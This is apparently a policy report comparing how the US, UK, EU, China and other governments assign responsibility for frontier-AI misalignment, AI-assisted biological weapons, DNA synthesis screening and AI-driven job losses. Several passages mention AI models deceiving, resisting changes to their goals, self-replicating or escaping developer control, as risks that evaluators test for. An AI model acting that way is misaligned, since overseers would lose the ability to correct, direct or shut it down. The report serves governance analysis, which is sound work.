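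Loss of control is not on the list. It would most likely fall under the work on agents, but the published description of that work repeats the one for cybersecurity word for word, probably by mistake. This makes it unclear whether the institute tests agents for disobeying their instructions or only for their ability to help an attacker. Its plans for 2027 include better evaluation methods, French expertise in adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a model fail) and following up the diagnosis of incidents, any of which could cover misalignment.

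France and Britain place their evaluators similarly close to the prime minister, but only Britain's AISI says openly that it studies loss of control, so being close to the centre of government does not determine what an institute looks for.

### The European Union

The EU has gone furthest in writing misalignment into its rules. The AI Office is in charge, and the European Commission set it up in early 2024 inside its directorate for digital policy. The office both promotes European AI and supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It is another dual-mandate agency, although it has a separate unit for AI safety.

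The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models. The law presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The company must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's preamble mentions control problems related to alignment with human intent, but its articles leave the details open.

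The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, supplies them. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must always consider four systemic risks:

1. help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. loss of control
3. help with cyber-attacks
4. harmful manipulation of people

The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment, deception and a model's resistance to having its goals changed among the possible causes. This is much more precise than anything in the American order of June 2026 or the British ministerial statements, and it gives developers specific behaviours to test for. Companies may decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but the Act's duties still bind them. The Commission gained the power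 to enforce those duties, including by inspecting models, on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable.

The Act does not, however, cover AI systems that armed forces, security agencies or their contractors use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so a Commission office could hardly have overseen these systems. A company that sells a model to civilian customers must still comply, even if an army also buys it. But if the army builds the model into its own system, the AI Office has no authority to ensure that system stays under control.

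Responsibility for the same model can therefore shift from the EU to a national government, depending on who uses it. INESIA's research serves both levels, supporting the AI Act and informing the French state's response to national-security threats.

### Asia, Canada and Australia

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The Cabinet Office coordinates the other ministries with an interest in the institute, including defence. The institute's September 2024 evaluation guide covers ten topics, including toxic output, fairness, privacy and robustness. It addresses high-risk and unintended uses but has no heading for loss of control. A 2025 law added a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister to provide political direction, while the technical work remains with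 the agency.

South Korea launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory under the Ministry of Science and ICT. At the launch, the ministry asked it to address risks from technical limitations, human misuse and the potential loss of control over AI. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, provides a legal basis for the institute and requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. Like the EU, South Korea links an evaluator to legal duties, but it leaves supervision to a ministry that also promotes the industry.

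In May 2024 Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The centre gets part of its funding from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, an agency of the digital ministry that both develops and regulates the sector. The institute works on testing, safe model design, checking the origin of content, and governance. Loss of control was not listed as a separate area of work. However, in its January 2026 guidance on AI agents, the authority asks organisations to limit what agents can do and to keep people accountable for them, which is relevant to passive loss of control.

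India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The ministry coordinates universities and other research partners, which carry out the projects. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control among the risks the country should assess, but do not make the institute specifically responsible for it. Under the guidelines, the institute does research, testing and advisory work, while existing regulators handle enforcement.

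Canada's institute, launched in November 2024, is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry department. It shares the initials CAISI with the American centre, but the two are not connected. The National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses, while CIFAR, a research organisation, funds academics. The institute broadly aims to understand and reduce the risks of advanced AI. It has supported the Alignment Project with AISI, which suggests an interest in misalignment that goes beyond the wording of its mandate.

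In November 2025, the Australian government announced an institute within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources that would start work in early 2026. Its tasks are to monitor and test new AI capabilities, share information about risks and advise where existing laws fall short. This description is broad enough to cover misaligned models but does not mention them specifically.

### China

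China divides responsibility for frontier models by function. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which is also an office of the Communist Party, has the most direct control over what reaches the public. Developers must register public-facing generative AI services with it and show that the services meet its requirements, which include tests of political and other content. These tests check what a chatbot will say and are not designed to detect whether an agent would deceive its operator.

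China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology develops the AI industry and writes technical standards, including through an AI standards committee it created in December 2024. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and helps set rules for the ethical review of research projects. Two security ministries have narrower jobs. The Ministry of Public Security polices cybercrime and network security, and the Ministry of State Security deals with espionage and foreign threats. Seven bodies signed China's 2023 rules for generative AI, including the Cyberspace Administration and the ministries of industry, science and public security.

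In China, a national standards committee working under the Cyberspace Administration published an AI safety governance framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The revised version includes preventing loss of control as one of its principles. The framework is not law, and it does not specify which ministry would act if a Chinese model escaped its developer's control.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It was launched in February 2025, around the international AI summit in Paris, and links universities, state-backed laboratories and a think tank of the industry ministry. Its Chinese name translates roughly as "China AI development and safety research network", which is a better description because it has no legal authority over developers. Some members do relevant research, such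 as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published tests of frontier models in July 2025 that covered deception and self-replication. But other governments can discuss misalignment with CnAISDA's experts without reaching the Chinese officials who would have to act.

### The commonest arrangement

Counting the American centre, which is in the Commerce Department, eight of the ten evaluators are under ministries or departments for industry, science or digital affairs. Singapore's institute is in a university but is included in the eight because of its funding. None of the ten is in a defence ministry or an intelligence service. The NSA does cyber testing alongside the American centre under a separate arrangement.

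Only three of the nine evaluators outside the United States, those of the UK, the EU and South Korea, clearly have explicit responsibility for misalignment. Entries in the table with older dates are more likely to be outdated, because these arrangements can change quickly. Britain, for example, moved its institute to another department within days of a change of prime minister.

| Jurisdiction | Main evaluator | Where it sits | Misalignment or loss of control in its mandate | As of |
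|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AISI | Cabinet Office; briefs the prime minister | Yes, in its own description of its remit | November 2026 |
| France | INESIA | Partnership steered by the SGDSN and the economy ministry | Not named among its four areas of work | December 2026 |
| European Union | AI Office | Commission's digital directorate | Yes, through the code of practice | August 2026 |
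| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Agency under the economy ministry | Not a separate topic in its evaluation guide | September 2025 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | State laboratory under the science ministry | Yes, since its launch | January 2026 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | University, with funding from an agency of the digital ministry | Not named | January 2026 |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Programme of the electronics and IT ministry | Named in national guidelines, not specifically assigned to the institute | November 2025 |
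| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Industry department | Not named, but supports alignment research | July 2025 |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Industry department | Not named | November 2025 |
| China | No single official evaluator | Several ministries; CnAISDA links research bodies | Named in a national framework without a clear owner | September 2025 |

Most of these evaluators cooperate through an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. LNE counted ten members when France joined, including the United States and Kenya. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members changed the network's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name drops "safety", as the British and American institutes had done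 earlier that year, and describes the members' shared technical work. In one early exercise, Singapore, Japan and Britain led joint tests of models in several languages, and France supplied data for the cybersecurity part, according to InDiplomacy. The network can help its members agree on how to measure a model's behaviour, but it cannot force a developer to change that behaviour.

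## Who is responsible for AI-assisted biological weapons?

None of the governments compared here makes a single agency responsible for biological misuse. The French and American evaluators examine what models can do in biology, but their published mandates do not mention misalignment, so testing covers biological misuse better than it covers loss of control. Most of the legal powers, however, still belong to several agencies that were dealing with dangerous pathogens long before chatbots existed.

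### Why so many agencies have a claim

Someone who wanted to misuse biology would need knowledge, materials and a place to work, and different officials oversee each. AI evaluators measure how much of that knowledge a model provides. Science and trade officials deal with the companies that sell synthetic DNA, and safety inspectors visit laboratories. Police forces and defence ministries look for weapons, while public health agencies look for unusual illness.

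*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), divides prevention alone into four problems: general-purpose AI models, biological data, specialised biological AI tools, and DNA synthesis together with laboratory regulation. The specialised tools are models that work on proteins or genomes instead of ordinary text. Universities and small companies make many of them, and a government's testing agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic does not cover those.

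Foreign ministries also have a claim, because they handle the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. No agency was already responsible for misalignment, so governments could assign it to a new institute.

The technology is also useful. *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a UK government progress report of 14 July, says a University of Cambridge team has developed the first vaccine designed entirely by AI. It also warns that easier access to biological skills raises the risk of accidents and weapons. A health ministry that wants vaccines sooner and an interior ministry that worries about terrorists can therefore want different rules for the same model.

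### The British answer of January 2026

On 14 January 2026 the British government gave an unusually direct account of who is responsible for this risk. The account came in Narayan's reply to an MP, who had asked DSIT whether the government had defined a threshold of dangerous capability in frontier models that would trigger action, including for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

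He wrote that DSIT had policy responsibility for "promoting responsible AI innovation and uptake". The Home Office, Foreign Office, Cabinet Office and Ministry of Defence together managed the risks from these and other dangerous weapons, which included defining thresholds for harm. DSIT did not set thresholds "in risk domains owned by other departments".

AISI, still part of DSIT, studied new security risks from AI, including whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It worked with outside experts and leading AI companies to understand what advanced models could do, and advised on technical safeguards. Its research helped other departments make decisions based on evidence while AI still delivered economic growth. Narayan also cited AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* on how the risks might develop.

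The MP had asked whether a threshold existed, but Narayan explained only who would define one. The four departments may have a secret threshold or none. Narayan also did not say how they divide the work or who decides if they disagree.

The July progress report shows part of how responsibility is divided. It assigns 15 intended outcomes for biological security, covering natural outbreaks as well as attacks, to nine lead bodies. The Home Office leads on the border, the Ministry of Defence on microbial forensics (tracing where a germ came from), and the Foreign Office on the international response. The Cabinet Office leads on response plans and on a "Biothreats Radar" that 14 departments and agencies use to track outbreaks. The Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, a joint unit of several departments, leads on preventing states and terrorists from getting biological weapons.

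### When a test finds something dangerous

If an unreleased model could really help someone make a biological weapon, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has a good chance of noticing. Its chemical and biological team includes virologists, machine-learning researchers and long-standing policy specialists, according to its summer 2026 job advert, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, and staff get access to several frontier models before release. In September, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

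AISI can tell the developer what it found, suggest safeguards and brief other departments. Under the January answer, the four departments that own weapons risks are then responsible for deciding whether the capability is too dangerous. They would have to decide quickly, because the developer may have a release date.

If they agreed that the model should not be released, they would have few ways to stop it. The same MP had asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI judged a serious risk of this kind. Narayan replied that the government believed in regulating AI "at the point of use" and that laws for particular sectors gave it powers. His example was the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts. He also mentioned legislation on high-risk chemical and biological incidents, and AISI's partnership with the laboratories.

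None of these lets ministers delay a release. Procurement law could stop a ministry from buying the model, but everyone else could still use it. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon, but prosecutors would act against the person who used the model, after its release. The decision to delay would be the developer's, so ministers would have to persuade it. That might well work, since a company has strong reasons not to ignore such a warning.

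AISI's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 shortened the route by putting the evaluator inside one of the four departments that define the thresholds. Three months earlier, the Cabinet Office had taken over the Integrated Security Fund from the Foreign Office, as Starmer (2026), then prime minister, told Parliament. The fund had allocated £15 million to address gaps in biological security. The Cabinet Office now has the testers, the response plans and some of the money, which makes it the closest thing Britain has to a lead owner, but AISI's move did not create any legal powers over companies.

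The break-up of DSIT also left it unclear who is responsible for guidance on synthetic DNA. On 14 July DSIT was still the lead department for responsible innovation in biology, which includes this guidance. The UK government fact sheet on who took over DSIT's work, published eight days later, does not mention synthetic DNA.

New laws may follow. In the July report, the outgoing government promised to scope options for legislation, including on "dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities". Its successor seems to have kept the idea. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg story from August, reports that ministers were considering new biological weapons legislation and whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions that hold large genetic datasets.

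### The American agencies

In the United States, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) writes much of the policy, while other agencies have the laboratories, inspectors and money. OSTP's role comes from an order on biological research that President Trump signed on 5 May 2025. The order called for an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more harmful) and directed OSTP to revise or replace the rules on synthetic DNA.

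The AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could help malicious people make harmful pathogens. It recommended that institutions with federal research money buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, and that OSTP bring government and industry together to share information about suspicious customers. Under the plan, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, would build evaluations with the national security agencies.

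The full policy on dangerous research followed a year later, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said it fulfilled the May 2025 order. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the 12-page policy applies when researchers plan to create a dangerous agent that a computer helped design. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, is still allowed unless it involves an "entity of concern". OSTP will convene a group from several agencies to monitor research that combines AI and biology.

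The distinction between computer and laboratory work is easy to apply and protects a lot of harmless research, but it leaves AI-assisted design to a group whose stated job is to monitor.

The other agencies each hold a piece:

- **HHS** has the broadest role. It funds most federal biomedical research through the National Institutes of Health and prepares the medical response to an attack. With the Department of Agriculture it also runs the select agent programme, under which laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must register and accept inspections. It does not regulate AI developers.
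- **Homeland Security** has a laboratory in Maryland that analyses biological evidence for investigators. Its office for countering weapons of mass destruction wrote the government's 2024 report on AI and such weapons. The administration's budget request for 2026 proposed to dissolve that office and spread its functions around the department.
- **Energy** owns three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which also have deep expertise in biological weapons, according to Horizon. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, named Energy, the defence department and the intelligence agencies as places where evaluation of these risks could sit.
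- **CAISSI**, the Commerce testing centre, can examine biological capabilities, but only with developers' consent.
- **The export-control bureau**, also in Commerce, licenses exports of certain pathogens, toxins and laboratory equipment, including some DNA synthesisers. After the controls that Commerce placed on an Anthropic model in June 2026, it could perhaps restrict foreign access to a model on biological grounds as well.

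No official on this list has a job like the one the NSA director got in June 2026. The classified threshold in Executive Order 14409 is based only on cyber capability, so a model with alarming results in biology and ordinary results in hacking would not become a covered frontier model. CAISSI could warn the developer and the White House. The developer would then probably decide what to do, as in Britain, unless Commerce found a way to use export controls.

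### The European Union, France and China

The EU has the strongest legal powers over the models themselves. Its code of practice lists help with biological weapons as one of four systemic risks. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers. It can demand information about a model's biological risks, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do.

The EU and its member states divide the work that falls outside overseeing AI models. The Commission's health emergency authority, HERA, prepares medicines and equipment for a crisis, and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control monitors outbreaks. National governments remain responsible for policing, intelligence and defence. If an AI Office test suggested that a particular group was planning an attack, the office would have to turn to national police.

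The Commission's proposed Biotech Act would create another body, an Advisory Group on Biosecurity, to monitor emerging risks, including those from AI models in biology, according to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. The group would advise on some of the same models that the AI Office supervises.

In France, the SGDSN, an office near the top of government, connects AI testing with emergency planning. It helps steer INESIA and coordinates planning for the response to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, so the same office can see both a worrying test result and the response plans. At lower levels, the national medicines agency authorises laboratories to work with listed microbes and toxins, and the defence ministry has its own specialist laboratory.

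China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, makes the Communist Party's central national security body responsible for overall decisions. A coordination mechanism brings together the health, agriculture, science and foreign ministries and the armed forces. The health authorities supervise laboratories that handle human pathogens, the science ministry plays a leading role in biotechnology research safety, and the commerce ministry controls exports of sensitive biological goods.

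The Chinese law predates today's chatbots and does not make any agency responsible for testing AI models. The revised AI safety framework of September 2025 lists the risk that models will spread knowledge useful for biological and other weapons, but it is non-binding guidance. The Cyberspace Administration decides which public chatbots may operate, so it would most likely be the agency to take one offline, but the experts on pathogens work elsewhere.

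### One control followed through: screening DNA orders

Many laboratories order the DNA they need from a supplier. Suppliers that screen orders use software to compare the requested sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and they verify who the customer is. Some laboratories instead make DNA on site with their own machine, called a benchtop synthesiser.

Screening DNA synthesis orders does not depend on any AI company. A model can give advice or a design, but someone still has to turn the design into material. Good screening at that point works whichever model the person used, including an open model that no government has tested. It needs regular updating because AI can produce sequences that are not on any screening list.

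**The United States.** Rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA have moved between agencies, and from health policy to AI policy and then research-safety policy. HHS issued the first comprehensive federal guidance, which was voluntary, in 2010, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. President Biden's AI order then gave the task to the White House science office (OSTP), which published the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from HHS's preparedness office (ASPR). Trump's order of May 2025 called for a replacement, which left the path forward "uncertain", according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*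 (2026).

The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains how it works. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that an approved screening service has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

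The White House wrote the screening policy, but NIST, CAISI's parent agency, writes the technical standards and maintains the list of worrying sequences. It also verifies the screening services and tries to fool them with test orders. HHS and the Department of Agriculture keep the public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organisations. The system previously relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Screening services must now report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

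The policy punishes violations financially. A funding agency can cut off a grant immediately, and a violator can lose eligibility for federal funds for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, which lets the Justice Department sue people who defraud the government.

These penalties are serious for a university but don't affect a private company that takes no federal research money. A supplier that serves only private customers can skip screening and undercut competitors that pay for it. This helps explain why the industry wants regulation. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter calling for regulation, whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American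 DNA manufacturers.

If Congress extended the rule to everyone, it would have to choose an agency to run it. NTI wants the Commerce Department to write binding rules within a year and NIST to do the testing. ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) suggested clearer authority under the statutes behind the select agent programme, or under a similar law. Those statutes would give the job to HHS and the Agriculture Department, which already inspect laboratories and can refer violations for prosecution. Commerce knows the technology better through NIST, but it also promotes American industry. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises, among the dangers to plan for.

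California is considering its own screening bill. In The Scientist's *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a signatory of the open letter objects that customers could easily get around a patchwork of state rules.

The UK government published guidance for buyers and sellers of synthetic DNA in 2024. The *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* rests on existing law and calls for a "full-government, system wide approach". Nobody certifies suppliers under it, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty for that alone. DSIT and RAND Europe ran a survey to find out whether anyone was following it.

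The government planned to decide by July 2027 whether to put the guidance into law. The Star reports that one option would require suppliers to verify that their customers are legitimate and to report worrying requests to the authorities. Ministers have not yet had to say which department would enforce such a law. The Home Office is a plausible choice because it already oversees the security of dangerous pathogens, but DSIT staff wrote the guidance.

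**The European Union.** In December 2025 the Commission proposed a Biotech Act with common rules for screening synthetic nucleic acids. Health Commissioner Olivér Várhelyi presented it mainly as a way to help European biotechnology compete with China, according to EU Reporter's *Europe pushes to regain ground on competitors with new Biotech Act* (2025). The text on file at the Council of the EU cites "divergent or absent national rules" on screening. The proposal would require sellers of certain high-risk products to carry out screening and reporting, and it would cover benchtop machines. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares this mandatory approach with voluntary guidance, which is roughly the British model, and with conditions on EU research funding, which is roughly the American one.

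| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the rule | White House; NIST sets technical standards | DSIT wrote the guidance | Commission has proposed a law; Parliament and Council must adopt it |
| Checks compliance | NIST tests screening services; HHS and Agriculture list suppliers | Nobody certifies suppliers; DSIT commissioned a survey | National authorities, if the law follows the usual EU pattern |
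| Punishes a breach | Funding agencies; Justice Department for false claims | Nobody, for ignoring the guidance alone | National authorities, on the same assumption |
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science funding and their suppliers | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary | Sellers of listed products throughout the EU |
| As of | November 2026; in full force October 2027 | August 2026 | December 2025 |

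DNA crosses borders easily, so one country's rule can affect others. Hopkins expects American requirements to spread because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories. Suppliers without such customers will have less reason to comply, and somebody with bad intentions would look for those suppliers.

### Would a biological incident bring in different agencies?

In the United States, a scare over AI and biological weapons would almost certainly change which agencies lead on frontier AI. The NSA, Treasury and CISA lead now because the models that alarmed the White House in 2026 were good at hacking. Horizon expects that a comparable scare over biology would give a larger role to the offices that have historically handled biological incidents. It cites Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who thinks such a scare may come soon, and adds that many people are sceptical.

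A cyberattack leaves traces on computers, and engineers may connect it to an AI agent within days. Doctors would be the first to see an outbreak, and they would have no reason to think about AI. HHS would lead the medical response. If the outbreak looked deliberate, the FBI would investigate, with forensic help from Homeland Security and defence department laboratories. The NSA would have much less to do than in a cyberattack, unless a foreign state was involved.

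Investigators would probably ask about AI only once they had a suspect. They would then need the suspect's conversations with the model, which the developer holds and the FBI could obtain through a court. Someone would also have to determine whether the model had made a real difference or had repeated what was already in textbooks. CAISSI and the Energy laboratories have the skills to do this, but the June order assigns the task to neither. Even without AI, the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats.

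Britain would see less of a change at the top, because the Cabinet Office holds both AISI and the plans for a biological emergency. Below it, the UK Health Security Agency, counter-terrorism police and the defence laboratory at Porton Down would take over from the NCSC's cyber specialists. Thousands of people rehearsed the response to a fictional virus in Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, and the government used its Biothreats Radar in a real hantavirus outbreak in 2026. Officials have also run a first computer-based exercise in detecting genetic engineering. Such detection would help to show that an outbreak was deliberate, but not that an AI model had contributed to it.

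The remedies would differ too. Software companies can sometimes patch a flaw in hours, so early access to a model is valuable to them. Britain and its partners aim to develop vaccines and treatments for a new disease within 100 days, so a few weeks' warning would help a health agency far less than a bank.

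## Who is responsible for jobs lost to AI?

It is clearer which part of government handles job losses than which handles biological weapons. Labour ministries have dealt with unemployment for generations, whatever caused it, and they still provide much of the help for people who lose a job to AI. But they do not set taxes, and they often share responsibility for training and benefits with other bodies. None of the labour ministries compared here has clear authority to test a frontier model or to make its developer hand over data on how people use it.

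### The United States

Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Labor Department is to lead a "sustained Federal effort" to evaluate AI's effect on the labour market. The department is building an AI workforce hub for this, according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). The hub's government partners are the department's own Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and two statistical bureaus in the Commerce Department. The hub is supposed to publish regular analyses and plan for scenarios ranging from small to large effects on employment.

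Much of the hub's information will come from companies. The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page lists 41 founding partners that have promised to share data, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, large employers such as Walmart, and recruitment firms such as Indeed. Anthropic is not on the list. The acting labour secretary, Keith Sonderling, explained why the department needs these partners in Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026): "the government does not have the data." He promised to publish the findings, but the agreements are memorandums of understanding, so the companies probably have a good deal of say over what they share.

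BLS runs the surveys behind the monthly jobs report. In November 2026 employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). These totals cannot show whether AI contributed to the cuts. A separate BLS survey counts job openings, hires and departures, but not by occupation. Nine senators complained about this in a March letter, reproduced in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Better Federal Data on AI’s Impact* (2026). They wanted BLS to ask employers how many hires and layoffs were directly related to AI. The Census Bureau already asks some questions about AI in two of its business surveys.

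BLS also has trouble getting people to answer its surveys and believe its figures. President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in August 2025, accusing her without evidence of rigging the figures. The Senate confirmed a longtime BLS economist, Brett Matsumoto, as commissioner a year later.

The department has little power over layoffs. Under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, employers with at least 100 workers must give workers and state and local officials 60 days' notice of certain mass layoffs. The department does not enforce the law, so workers who don't get notice have to sue. It does fund training, with a heavy emphasis on apprenticeships. States largely run unemployment insurance, so payments vary from state to state. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a Democratic bill that would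 set federal minimum standards and extend benefits to 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, more than double November's rate.

In the White House, the Council of Economic Advisers analyses the economy and the National Economic Council coordinates policy, but neither pays benefits or runs training. The Treasury's role under the June 2026 order on frontier models does not cover employment. The Treasury also advises on taxes, but only Congress can change them. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed taxing large technology companies to pay for job training and a stronger safety net. McEntarfer is among the supporters quoted in his office's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

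AI companies have taken on a little of this responsibility. Anthropic and OpenAI's foundation are helping to fund Raise Us, a $500 million effort to help states and employers prepare workers, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026). This may well do some good, but the companies can decide how much to give and when to stop.

### Britain, the EU, China and Singapore

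The British government launched an AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026 to track AI's effects on jobs and advise ministers, with help from a panel of outside experts. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which announced the unit, ceased to exist six months later. The unit pays no benefits and has no power over employers, as those responsibilities belong to the departments behind it. The Department for Work and Pensions pays unemployment benefits, runs job centres and took over adult skills in September 2025. Employers notify the business department when they plan 20 or more redundancies at one site within 90 days, and the Treasury handles tax.

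Britain has two tools that the United States lacks. Its redundancy form has long listed new technology as a reason employers can choose, although it does not distinguish AI from other technology, such as a new packing machine. The Office for National Statistics, which is independent of ministers, can also require larger businesses to disclose information it needs for official statistics. It might be able to use this power to get usage data from an AI developer, but it would be using the power in a new way, and the demand would be hard to enforce if the developer kept its records abroad.

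The European Commission's employment directorate works mainly through national governments, which control benefits and most taxes. EU law requires employers to notify a national authority of mass layoffs and explain the reasons, and the layoffs generally cannot take effect until 30 days after the notice. The directorate manages EU money for training, including a fund for workers who lose their jobs in major restructuring, which can include automation. Unlike the AI Office, it cannot demand information from AI developers.

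China's Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security oversees employment services, vocational training and unemployment insurance. The National Bureau of Statistics produces the main unemployment rate. In January 2026 the ministry said it was preparing policies on AI's effects on employment. An employer that wants to cut at least 20 workers, or 10% of its staff, must consult its workers 30 days ahead and report its plan to the local labour authority.

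Chinese labour officials can sometimes act against job losses as well as count them. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, an arbitration panel found that a company had unlawfully dismissed a map-data worker after automating the job. The panel reasoned that adopting AI was the company's choice, not an unforeseeable change that made the contract impossible to carry out. However, Chinese law accepts major technological change as a ground for mass layoffs, so the ruling may protect individuals better than whole departments.

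Singapore's Ministry of Manpower probably has the most detailed information on layoffs. Any employer with at least ten staff must report every retrenchment, even of one person, within five working days of telling the worker. The ministry also runs compulsory labour surveys. A scheme that began in April 2025 pays some people who lose their jobs up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for work. But employers tell the ministry about layoffs after deciding on them, and the ministry has no part in testing AI models.

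| Government | Main jobs statistics | Who is told of layoffs | Retraining and benefits | Tax | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | BLS, in the Labor Department | Workers, states and local officials | Labor Department funds training; states run most benefits | Congress, with Treasury advice | December 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Office for National Statistics | Business department | Department for Work and Pensions | Treasury and Parliament | January 2026 |
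| European Union | Eurostat, from national data | National authorities | EU funds support training; benefits are national | Mostly national | January 2026 |
| China | National Bureau of Statistics | Local labour authorities | Human resources ministry and local governments | Central government | January 2026 |
| Singapore | Ministry of Manpower | Ministry of Manpower | Manpower ministry and public skills agencies | Finance ministry and Parliament | January 2026 |

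### Proposals to report AI layoffs

Several American bills try to fill the gap in the data. None of the federal ones had become law by early December 2026. The best known is the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner, which also has a House version. Every quarter, listed companies and federal agencies would have to report four numbers to the Labor Department:

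1. workers laid off because AI had replaced or automated what they did
2. workers hired because the employer had adopted AI
3. posts that somebody held in the previous quarter and that the employer had decided not to fill because of AI
4. workers being retrained because of AI

The department would write rules to decide which unlisted companies had to report, and BLS would publish the results within 60 days of the end of the quarter. The text the senators released sets no penalty for an employer that fails to report.

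Counting hires as well as losses is a good idea, because a figure for layoffs alone would make AI look worse for employment than it is. The third number is also useful, since employers can shrink a workforce without dismissing anyone. But suppose an accountancy firm would normally create ten new trainee posts and creates only four because AI does the junior work. Nobody held the other six posts, so the firm would not have to report them or file a layoff notice, and the graduates it turned away might never have worked long enough to claim unemployment insurance.

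This omission is serious because young people may feel the effects first. Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, told a Senate hearing in July that data on young workers in fields exposed to AI fitted "slower hiring" better than layoffs, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). She added that some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative models came out, so AI may not be the only cause.

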